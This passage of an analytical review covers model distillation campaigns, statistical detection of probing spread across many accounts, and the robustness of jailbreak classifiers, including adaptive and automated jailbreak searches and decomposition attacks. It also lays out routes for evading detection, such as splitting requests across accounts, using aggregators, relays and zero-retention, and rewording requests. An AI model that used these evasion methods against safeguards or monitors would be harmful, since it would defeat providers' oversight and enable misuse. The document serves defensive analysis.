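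The research projects in the review are small compared with the campaigns that providers have disclosed. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic process of generating training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then refining and scoring it. The researchers evidently saw distillation as normal research, since they published their methods under their own names. The Shanghai group also warned that relying on distillation too much could stifle original work.

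### China's reply and the accusers' interests

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory a day after its publication. *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (National Law Review, 2026) translates the response, in which a spokesperson calls the accusation baseless and describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. The ministry accuses the United States of double standards, saying that American companies "extensively distill Chinese models". It also argues that the US security agencies are protecting the commercial interests of a few companies, and that those companies' geographical restrictions are unfair. The ministry warns that China will take countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

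The charge of double standards is partly fair. Nvidia has trained models on the outputs of Chinese ones, and Elon Musk's xAI has distilled from OpenAI's models. But Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so an American company can use those without a false identity. In its statement, the ministry denies that there was any wrongdoing and criticises the restrictions that the fake accounts were meant to evade. It doesn't otherwise respond to the allegations about fake accounts and evasion, or say whether the government knew what the companies were doing.

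Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning spoke in more general terms, attributing China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the AP's questions.

The American accusers have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The US government already restricts those exports and announced further limits in November. If Chinese companies progressed mainly by copying, it is easier to argue that the restrictions work and only need better enforcement. On the day the agencies published their advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told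 an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

The advisory's timing was also politically useful, since President Trump and President Xi were due to meet later that month and AI was likely to come up. That doesn't make the advisory false, because governments often publish accusations when they expect them to have the most effect, whether or not the evidence is good.

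Sources with different interests also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, NDTV reports. All three sources were anonymous, and none published figures that could settle the disagreement.

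Some of the evidence is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic, the company that published it. Anthropic admits that an operator it had banned returned within days, and that its classifiers let two of the state-supported biology projects proceed largely unhindered. It also reports that most of the research at state institutions was ordinary civilian science, which it would have had no reason to mention if it only wanted to make China look bad.

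### Has a state searched for jailbreaks automatically?

None of these cases shows a state body running an automated search for jailbreaks. GTG-1002 manipulated Claude Code into helping with its attacks, but people can do that by hand. The lab that tried over twelve thousand techniques on Claude came much closer, but it wanted Claude's protected reasoning, and Anthropic describes it as a lab collecting training data, not as part of a government. The biology platform tested its own software automatically, but it did so to avoid Claude when Claude was likely to refuse. Google attributed the extraction attempts it described in February to researchers and private companies.

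The lack of such a case is weak evidence that no state has tried. An intelligence service could buy access through a transfer station, where its requests would be mixed with those of students and software developers. It could also do most of the work with open-weight models on its own computers and send only the most promising inputs to a commercial provider. The provider would then see a few requests from what looked like an ordinary customer.

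## How can a provider spot probing spread over thousands of accounts?

A provider can look for probing in a single request, in what one account does over days or weeks, or in the behaviour of many accounts together. Looking across more requests or accounts requires more data, but it can expose a campaign whose individual requests look harmless. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends all three approaches, telling American AI companies to look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.

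### Suspicious requests

Some requests are suspicious no matter who sends them. Anthropic has built classifiers that detect attempts to draw out a model's reasoning. In its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Another operator asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Wording like this isn't proof of probing, because a student who wants a worked solution may ask for something similar.

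The replay attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic left a technical sign that can be easier to judge. They reused reasoning data from one conversation in another, and a provider can in principle check where such data came from without interpreting any text. Anthropic now controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

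Many requests in a distillation campaign are ordinary questions about code or data, so a classifier that checks each request separately has nothing to flag in them. OpenAI therefore combines its classifiers with investigations into coordinated attempts.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Even a classifier built to detect a known kind of attack can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles 100 million requests a day, and its classifier catches 90% of attack requests and wrongly flags 1% of all others. On a day with 3 million attack requests, roughly the peak of Alibaba's campaign, the classifier flags 2.7 million of them and 970,000 ordinary requests. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are attacks, is 2.7 million divided by 3.67 million, or about 74%.

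On another day there are only 12,000 attack requests, as in the test that one lab ran to find ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. The classifier flags 10,800 of them and almost a million ordinary requests, so its precision is about 1%. It works as well as before, but there are far fewer attacks to find among the same number of customers. This is a problem for the provider, which would like to catch the small test before the large campaign starts.

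*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic's claim that its safeguards against extraction have "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%". The last two rows of the table use 0.1% as the false positive rate and keep the invented numbers for everything else.

| Attack requests per 100 million | Share of ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
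|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1% | 2.7 million | 970,000 | 74% |
| 12,000 | 1% | 10,800 | 999,880 | 1% |
| 3 million | 0.1% | 2.7 million | 97,000 | 97% |
| 12,000 | 0.1% | 10,800 | 99,988 | 10% |

Even at 0.1%, nine out of ten alarms on the quiet day are false, so a provider that banned an account after one alarm would mostly ban paying customers.

Checking flagged requests a second time reduces false alarms. According to The Tribune, Anthropic's classifier against extraction works in two stages. In the example with 12,000 attacks and a 1% error rate, about one request in 8,000 is an attack, but among the requests the first stage flags, about one in 94 is. If a second classifier with the same error rates examined only the flagged requests, it would keep 9,720 attacks and about 10,000 false alarms, raising precision to 49%. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes.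 In practice, the second classifier will often wrongly flag the same ordinary requests as the first.

### The account over time

A provider can also wait for an account to show other signs, some of which don't depend on the content of its requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists such signs from the advisory, including use around the clock without normal human variation, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and sudden changes in the identifying metadata sent with requests. The agencies also recommend closer monitoring of individual subscriptions with traffic on the scale of a whole business.

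These signs make sense for a subscription meant for one person, because people sleep and most new customers try a product for a while before they use it to the limit. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money, so one personal account might serve several people. This may also be why the list includes unusual ratios between subscriptions and API use. A company that needs a model for its software would normally buy API access, not hundreds of personal subscriptions.

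The same signs are weaker evidence when they come from an API key. A customer service bot answers questions through the night, and a new product can go from no users to thousands in a day. Metadata may change only because the customer has updated their software. An account in a large network may show none of these signs, since the accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about six exchanges a day.

An account's history also helps with the false alarms. Suppose the provider ignores single flags and acts only when the classifier flags at least five of ten requests from one account. For an ordinary account, the chance of exactly k flags is

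C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of ten. Adding up the chances for five to ten flags gives about 2.4 in 100 million. If the day's traffic came from ten million accounts with ten requests each, the provider would wrongly flag an ordinary account about once every four days. An account that sent only attacks would almost certainly reach five flags. If 1,200 such accounts sent the 12,000 attack requests, the provider would find nearly all of them, with hardly any false alarms.

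That result is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are independent of each other. False alarms usually have a cause, often the nature of the customer's work. For example, a security researcher hired to test a company's software sends requests containing malicious code, descriptions of break-ins and questions about weak points day after day. If the classifier wrongly flags 60% of her requests, she has an 83% chance of getting at least five flags in any ten requests.

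A few such customers can undo most of the improvement. If 1,000 of the ten million accounts belong to people like her, the provider would flag about 830 of them along with the 1,200 attackers, and precision would drop from almost 100% to 59%. The provider might not notice this from its overall error rate, because these researchers cause only about 6,000 of the million false alarms a day. The classifier can therefore have an average error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, and still flag one group of customers nearly all the time. The provider would have to measure the error rate for accounts and professions as well as for requests.

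A provider could also let researchers register, so that investigators know what to expect from them. But impostors could register too. Anthropic said in February that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up organisations, and that it had strengthened verification for all three.

The five-flag rule also fails when attacks are only part of an account's traffic. If five of an account's ten requests are attacks, the rule catches it 61% of the time. With three attacks, the chance falls to about 0.15%, and with one, to roughly one in a million. A proxy service that also serves ordinary customers produces this mix without trying to hide the attacks.

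### What a group of accounts has in common

A provider can look for links between accounts that are too quiet or too mixed to judge one by one. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked DeepSeek's accounts, for example. Anthropic also describes signs in the content, such as highly repetitive prompts, enormous volume in a few subjects, and prompts that closely match what is most valuable for training a model. Its systems include "behavioral fingerprinting" and separate tools for finding coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. The US agencies also list coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts.

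Any one of these links can mislead. For example, thousands of strangers may send similar prompts because they use the same coding tool, which adds the same long instructions to every request. Several weak links together can still be convincing, because those strangers would have no reason to start and stop at the same minute and pay with the same few cards.

Once the provider has identified a group of accounts, it can add up their flags. Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts that each send ten requests a day, and one request in twenty is an attack. If the attacks are scattered at random, the five-flag rule probably won't catch any of the accounts. But with the classifier from the earlier example, the group produces about 545 flags a day. A thousand ordinary accounts would produce about 100, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 30, so the excess is clear even though no individual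 account stands out.

The excess doesn't show who is responsible, since a security company with 1,000 employees could produce the same one. The calculation also depends on the provider grouping the right accounts. If the group includes 20,000 unrelated customers, the 445 extra flags are harder to see among about 2,100 ordinary ones, and any ban on the group will also affect those customers.

OpenAI's July case shows why grouping is useful but difficult. The operators' 4,000 users averaged about two matching prompts a day each, so their activity stood out only because the prompts fitted one extraction pattern. But different operators can use the same technique, and academic researchers were also testing ways of extracting reasoning that month.

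A ban can also reveal more links between accounts, because the traffic may move to other accounts, as Alibaba's did. Accounts that become busy with the same kind of requests just after a ban are worth investigating.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that its newer defences reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. These defences include account controls and protection for reasoning data as well as classifiers, so the reduction can't all be attributed to detection. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. Two hours would still allow about 250,000 exchanges at Alibaba's peak rate, or about 2,500 at the rate of Moonshot's relay.

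The reduction is hard to verify because Anthropic can only measure extraction that it recognises. If some operators have learned to look like ordinary customers, they would drop out of the count while still collecting data. Others may have moved to other providers, in which case extraction would have fallen less across the industry than at Anthropic. IBTimes UK, citing an anonymously sourced report in The Information, writes that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

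### Comparing requests with earlier ones

Much of the research on this problem concerns stateful detection, which compares each request with earlier ones. This work began with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker who can't see a classifier's inner workings has to submit a picture many times with tiny changes, learning from each answer, until the program labels it wrongly.

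Chen, Carlini and Wagner noticed that this produces a long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users have little reason to submit. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), they trained a neural network to recognise similar pictures and found that it easily detected the leading attacks of the time. They also tested their defence against "query blinding", a general strategy in which the attacker disguises the pictures so that they no longer look similar.

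Most later systems follow the same steps, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes. The system turns each incoming query into a compact set of features and compares these with the features of every stored query. If any match is closer than a set threshold, the system rejects the query or bans the account. A looser threshold catches more disguised attacks but also flags more ordinary users whose queries happen to be alike.

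According to *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a rival system, the first detector ran only on small datasets because its similarity network was hard to train. Comparing queries also took a lot of computation, so the detector cleared its memory each time it caught an attack query. It therefore caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack. An attacker with many accounts could lose some of them and continue with the rest.

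Blacklight compares short fingerprints of the pictures, called hashes, which takes much less computation. It reduced the rate at which leading attacks fooled the classifier to as low as 0%, but those attacks weren't designed to evade it.

Adaptive attackers did better. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the size and direction of each change to keep successive pictures just far enough apart to avoid the threshold. It also criticises comparisons between individual queries for causing false alarms when harmless queries happen to be similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) cites another kind of attack, which changes the frequencies in a picture instead of individual pixels and gets past Blacklight.

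The 2026 paper proposes examining the answers as well as the queries. An attacker gradually approaching a wrong label receives answers that are related over time, even if the pictures look different. The detector uses two phases to find the attack queries within a longer sequence, and the experiments include attacks designed to evade it. By analogy, a jailbreak search might produce a similar pattern, with refusals followed by partial answers and then full ones, but the experiments tested image classifiers.

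Checking requests for similarity is less useful for language models in general. It should work against programs that make small random changes to one request and send it thousands of times, because the versions remain recognisable. It should also catch a fixed instruction like the one Alibaba added to every request. But an attacker can use a model to reword a request so thoroughly that the two versions share hardly any words, which leaves no series of near-copies to detect.

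Copying a model used to produce similar queries too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes an older method of model stealing, in which the attacker slightly alters each query to make the next one, looking for inputs that the copy still gets wrong. Modern distillation uses more varied queries, because a student model learns more from a wide range of questions. Ordinary API traffic, however, is often repetitive. For example, an app that summarises invoices sends the same instructions with every invoice. A detector built to catch similar pictures could therefore flag the invoice app and miss the distillation campaign.

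### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

An attacker can also divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless, ask for each part separately and put the answers together. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A detector that searches for similar requests won't find it, because the parts may have nothing in common except their purpose.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for testing AI agents against such attacks. A GPT-4o model divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. It had access only to the task and a description of the environment, as a real attacker would. No subtask was supposed to contain both the ability and the specific details that made the whole task harmful. For example, one subtask might call for a general tool while another supplied the target.

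Three guard models, which are classifiers that check text for harmful content, then assessed each subtask without seeing the rest of the task. None of them was used to build the benchmark. The researchers also compared the guard models' classifications with human judgements on a random sample of 150 subtasks, about a tenth of the total. These checks were meant to confirm that each subtask looked harmless by itself. When it does, a more accurate single-request classifier won't help, because the evidence isn't in the individual request.

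A monitor that reads the whole conversation has a better chance, but it has to work out an unstated purpose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can list all harmful intentions in advance, so a monitor can't rely on checking requests against a list. The benchmark includes a difficult version of the attack, adopted from work published in 2025, in which every second request is harmless and unrelated to the task. A six-part task then takes twelve requests, half of them misleading.

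The attacker can also send the parts at different times or to different tools and agents, so that nobody sees the full sequence. Using different accounts would have the same effect. A provider would have to link the accounts before its monitor could put the parts in order. This is much harder than counting flags, because the individual parts may not produce any.

The monitor can sometimes catch a divided task before the last part arrives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent working through such a task typically does some harm, such as getting hold of passwords or collecting data from websites, several requests before the one that completes the task. However, developers also have agents log in to systems and collect data from websites, so flagging these steps would again cause false alarms.

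### Traffic the provider can't see

All of these methods work only if the provider sees enough traffic to compare. Transfer stations, and labs that relay their own customers' questions, make the comparison difficult because they mix requests from many unrelated people. Shared payments or addresses may lead investigators to the station, but not to the customer who sent a particular request.

Probing is also harder to spot when operators buy access through cloud companies and aggregators. According to the US agencies, the aggregators automatically obscure details about the user. An aggregator may know which customer sent a request, while the provider sees only that it came from the aggregator. If an operator sends 3,000 requests a day through each of four sellers, each seller sees only a quarter of the campaign and may have a payment record that the others lack. The companies would have to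 share their findings to see the whole campaign, and the advisory urges them to do so.

Sometimes the provider has no record to examine because it has agreed not to keep a customer's requests and replies, an arrangement called zero data retention. Businesses with medical files, legal documents or confidential code have good reasons to want this. OpenAI, for example, exempts approved customers from logging. Anthropic also lacked records when it investigated the life scientists' platform.

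If a provider doesn't store the text of requests, classifiers can still check each request as it passes, and the provider may still know how many requests an account sent and who paid for them. But investigators can't go back and read the text, and a stateful detector has no earlier requests to compare with new ones. Investigators also can't run a new classifier on last month's traffic, which matters because a provider often recognises a technique only after someone has used it for a while.

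Storing hashes instead of text, as Blacklight does with pictures, might be a compromise, because a provider could recognise a repeated instruction without keeping the conversation around it. But a hash still comes from the customer's data, and someone who guesses the original text can use the hash to confirm the guess. Customers who have paid for zero retention may not accept hashing either.

Slow campaigns also benefit when providers delete ordinary logs after a fixed time. OpenAI observed the summer campaign from 1 to 28 July. If it had strictly applied its default 30-day limit, the earliest evidence would have expired three days after it stopped the operation.

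Longer storage and closer inspection would expose more innocent people. On the quiet day in the earlier example, staff who read every flagged request would read almost a million ordinary ones to find 10,800 attacks. Some of the people affected may not be the provider's customers, like those whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Anthropic.

A provider can intrude less on customers' privacy by checking payments, timing and volume automatically, and having staff read requests only when an account or group already looks suspicious. This protects most customers' conversations, but the provider must still record who pays for each account and when they use it. Detection also then depends on metadata, which transfer stations and aggregators obscure.

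## How well do refusals and classifiers hold up against a persistent attacker?

Refusals and classifiers act on a single request or conversation, so they can stop an attack immediately, whereas linking accounts to each other can take investigators days. They can do this even if the provider knows nothing about the sender. But attackers can study them more easily than other safeguards, because attackers can see whether each attempt was blocked.

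### How they work

Providers usually train a model to refuse by having people or other models compare possible answers, then rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. This gives the model a strong tendency to decline certain requests, but no fixed list of forbidden ones, so an unfamiliar wording can still get an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic's safeguards team added known attacks to the training data, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

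The team therefore put separate classifiers around the model. They started with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote large numbers of allowed and prohibited requests and replies, and other programs translated and reworded them or disguised them with known jailbreaks. The harmless examples help the classifiers learn not to block the whole subject.

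The team used this material to train an input classifier for requests and an output classifier for replies. After each word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

On a sample of prompts from human testers, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The rate was low even for the unprotected model, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

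Classifiers are trained models too, so unfamiliar inputs can also fool them. An attacker has to get past both the classifiers and the model's own refusals, and still receive a useful answer. Disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two worries them because it suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

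### Why the test has to adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to send it a fixed set of known attacks. This shows whether the defence stops old attacks, which may resemble ones its developers trained it on, but an adaptive attacker would try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded on more than 90% of the test tasks against most of the defences.

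Two of the defences added instructions or markings to help the model ignore prompt injections. Fixed attacks had succeeded against them on as few as 1% of tasks, but adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers used as filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth.

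Other classifiers may not fail as badly as these did. Nasr and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers, and at least three of their four filters were small models. They also gave the attacking program each filter's confidence score, which shows how close an attempt came to getting through and which a provider would normally keep secret. Many of the tests concerned prompt injection, where a malicious instruction can look like any other. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

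The study is stronger evidence about testing than about any particular product. A low success rate against fixed attacks is almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker will achieve. Even an adaptive test can show only that a defence is broken, not that it is safe, because someone may later find an attack the testers missed.

Human attackers also still outperformed automated ones. On a selected set of tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since a task counted as a success for them if any one of hundreds of people solved it. But it shows that a provider that tests only with programs will miss some attacks.

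### Anthropic's tests in 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 paper, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best tester got answers to six questions across all of their reports.

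One report seemed to succeed at first, but a programming error had let part of a reply through after the output classifier flagged it. A classifier can therefore flag a reply correctly and still fail to protect the model. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, for example with long answers that earned points without being very useful.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

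The practical version stopped more than 95% of a set of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. But the set of attacks was fixed, which is the weakness Nasr and colleagues criticise. The 2025 paper therefore shows that one system resisted people who adapted their attacks and that another had low enough overhead to use, but it doesn't show both for the same system.

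The 2026 successor comes much closer. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs, including a new version of the older pair of classifiers. The researchers counted a flaw as serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Customer requests refused | Running cost (older pair = 100) |
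|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's clearest gain is in cost. It costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier, mainly because its first screen is so cheap. Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. The paper compares this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% for the older pair in its own table is a fairer comparison. Some of the requests the new system would have refused may have been real attacks, so its rate of wrong refusals could be below 0.05%.

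The evidence for greater security is weaker because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the two-stage design, there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, assuming every attempt is equally likely to find one. If it were no better than the older pair, the chance would be about 12%. The team also changed the questions and payments between some rounds, and the designs protected different Claude models.

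Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants in the paid programme for the two-stage design had also found none, but experts outside the programme later found several using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system's result may therefore depend partly on who attacked it and how.

### What government testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacks companies' models to help the companies improve their safeguards. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every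 system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some attack.

Even after a 40-fold increase, a jailbreak takes only a few hours, which is well within the means of a criminal group. The improvement is also uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute attributes it to companies' investment in protecting against a subset of misuse, and says other requests remain much easier. His team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. A buyer therefore can't infer how safe one provider's model is from tests of another's.

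Cyber misuse has been difficult to block even in recent models. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

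The next model, GPT-5.6, had similar problems. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced the reported attacks and taken measures against them. UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

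The time it takes to find a jailbreak is only part of what makes it dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that also covers how much they improve on existing tools, how many kinds of task they work for and how easy they are to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Improvement over existing tools counts most, and a jailbreak that only gives attackers what they can already buy scores zero on that measure, however quickly someone found it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

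### An attacker who can afford to fail

The tests with human experts don't cover attackers who can automate hundreds of thousands of attempts. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The search took about 660,000 requests and $330 against Anthropic's system, and 800,000 requests and $210 against OpenAI's. By UK AISI's count, people had previously attacked Anthropic's system for more than 3,700 hours and fully succeeded only once.

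The institute scored answers to new harmful biology questions by checking for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. Against OpenAI's, it reached 75.6%. The search targeted only the classifiers, so the institute used a basic human-found jailbreak to get past the main model's trained refusals. It says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop.

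The testers in Anthropic's final programme made about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that some already automated their attempts. At that rate, 660,000 attempts would take one person nearly 5,800 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. For an automated attacker, the main cost is the requests, which here cost about a twentieth of a cent each.

However, UK AISI ran the search on accounts that were exempt from bans. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reports that the search triggers many flags, and therefore recommends monitoring across many requests as well as checking each one. On standard accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to bans. The $330 figure also excludes months of research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with UK AISI's help.

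The institute's post doesn't include the number of requests the classifiers flagged. If they flagged one in ten, or 66,000 of the 660,000, and the provider closed each account after five flags, the attacker would need about 13,200 accounts to finish. That limit would stop someone with a few accounts, but Anthropic has described a proxy with more than 20,000.

An attacker's flags are easier to notice when the provider has linked the accounts. The search would produce 66,000 flags, while the same number of ordinary requests would produce 330 at the final Anthropic system's refusal rate of 0.05%. If the accounts weren't linked and the attacker spread the search over 100 days, it would add only 660 flags a day. A provider with 100 million ordinary requests a day would already have about 50,000 daily flags, so it probably wouldn't notice the increase in the total.

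The provider also has to notice the search before it succeeds. An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can use it on new questions while triggering far fewer flags, and may do so from an account that took no part in the search. Counting flags after that point would miss much of the misuse.

### Learning from the first attacks

A provider that discovers a working jailbreak can use it to improve its defences. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a single example helps. It assumed the provider could recognise a successful attack afterwards, perhaps with checks too slow or expensive to run while a customer waits.

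The researchers used six jailbreak methods and gave the defence one successful example of each. From each example, a language model tried to generate up to 1,000 variations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained an input classifier on the variations, together with harmless requests so that it would not learn to block those too. They call this process rapid response.

After retraining, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same six methods and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

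These are large effects for so little evidence, but the models were GPT-4o and two small open models, all now old. Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks in advance rather than letting an attacker study the retrained classifier and adapt to it, so this too was a test against fixed attacks. They acknowledge that someone who knows how the system responds might design attacks around it.

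An attacker could also restart an automated search after each repair. UK AISI says its technique is a general way of finding attacks and can't simply be patched. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against it, which the institute is helping to test. But each new search costs the attacker money and creates new flags. Davies argues in *Safeguards in 2025+* that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard, and that closing them after they are found is more realistic.

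The main objection to rapid response is that it begins only after an attack has worked. Peng and colleagues accept that it may be inadequate when a single reply can cause serious harm, because a provider can't take back instructions that someone has already saved. Rapid response works better when the attacker needs help over a long period, as in distillation, because the provider can cut off that help.

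Rapid response also depends on finding the jailbreak. If an attacker uses one for only a few questions and never publishes it, the provider has no example to learn from. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks can help, but only if honest researchers find the same ones as attackers.

### Narrow dangers and dual-use work

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic don't claim that their classifiers stop every harmful answer. They argue that someone without expert training needs detailed, correct help with most steps of making a weapon, and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. A system that lets a few harmful answers through may therefore still prevent an attacker from finishing the weapon.

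They support this with a simple model, which they call illustrative. In it, a project needs several steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If a project has ten steps and all of them need detailed answers, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes the chances are independent, but a universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because it works on most of the questions. Partial answers may also be enough for some steps, and an attacker with some training can fill in the gaps.

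UK AISI's search doesn't completely refute the argument either. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer accounts and could struggle to build such a search. A strict classifier for weapons of mass destruction also affects most customers very little, because few have a legitimate reason to ask for production instructions. For this narrow purpose, the classifiers seem worth having even though a skilled team can defeat them. They would be less reassuring if someone released a program that automated the difficult work.

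The argument is much weaker for dual-use work, where the same answer can help or harm people. In the 2025 tests, the classifier affected refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. For projects like the biological research at state-affiliated institutions, interpreting the request more accurately may not settle whether the provider should help.

In cybersecurity, legitimate and malicious requests often look the same. A company's security team may need to know how an attacker got in and whether the same method works on its other computers. An intruder could ask the same questions about the same software. A classifier can't tell from the text which of them has permission to test the computers.

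Refusing all such requests also harms defenders. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models slow down security teams during a live attack, while attackers don't face the same limits. He writes for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, and urges organisations to gain more control over the AI they use for defence. His concern is plausible because a few hours' delay matters when an intruder is already inside a network, whereas an attacker who meets a refusal may have time to try another model.

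## Can a provider make extracted outputs less useful?

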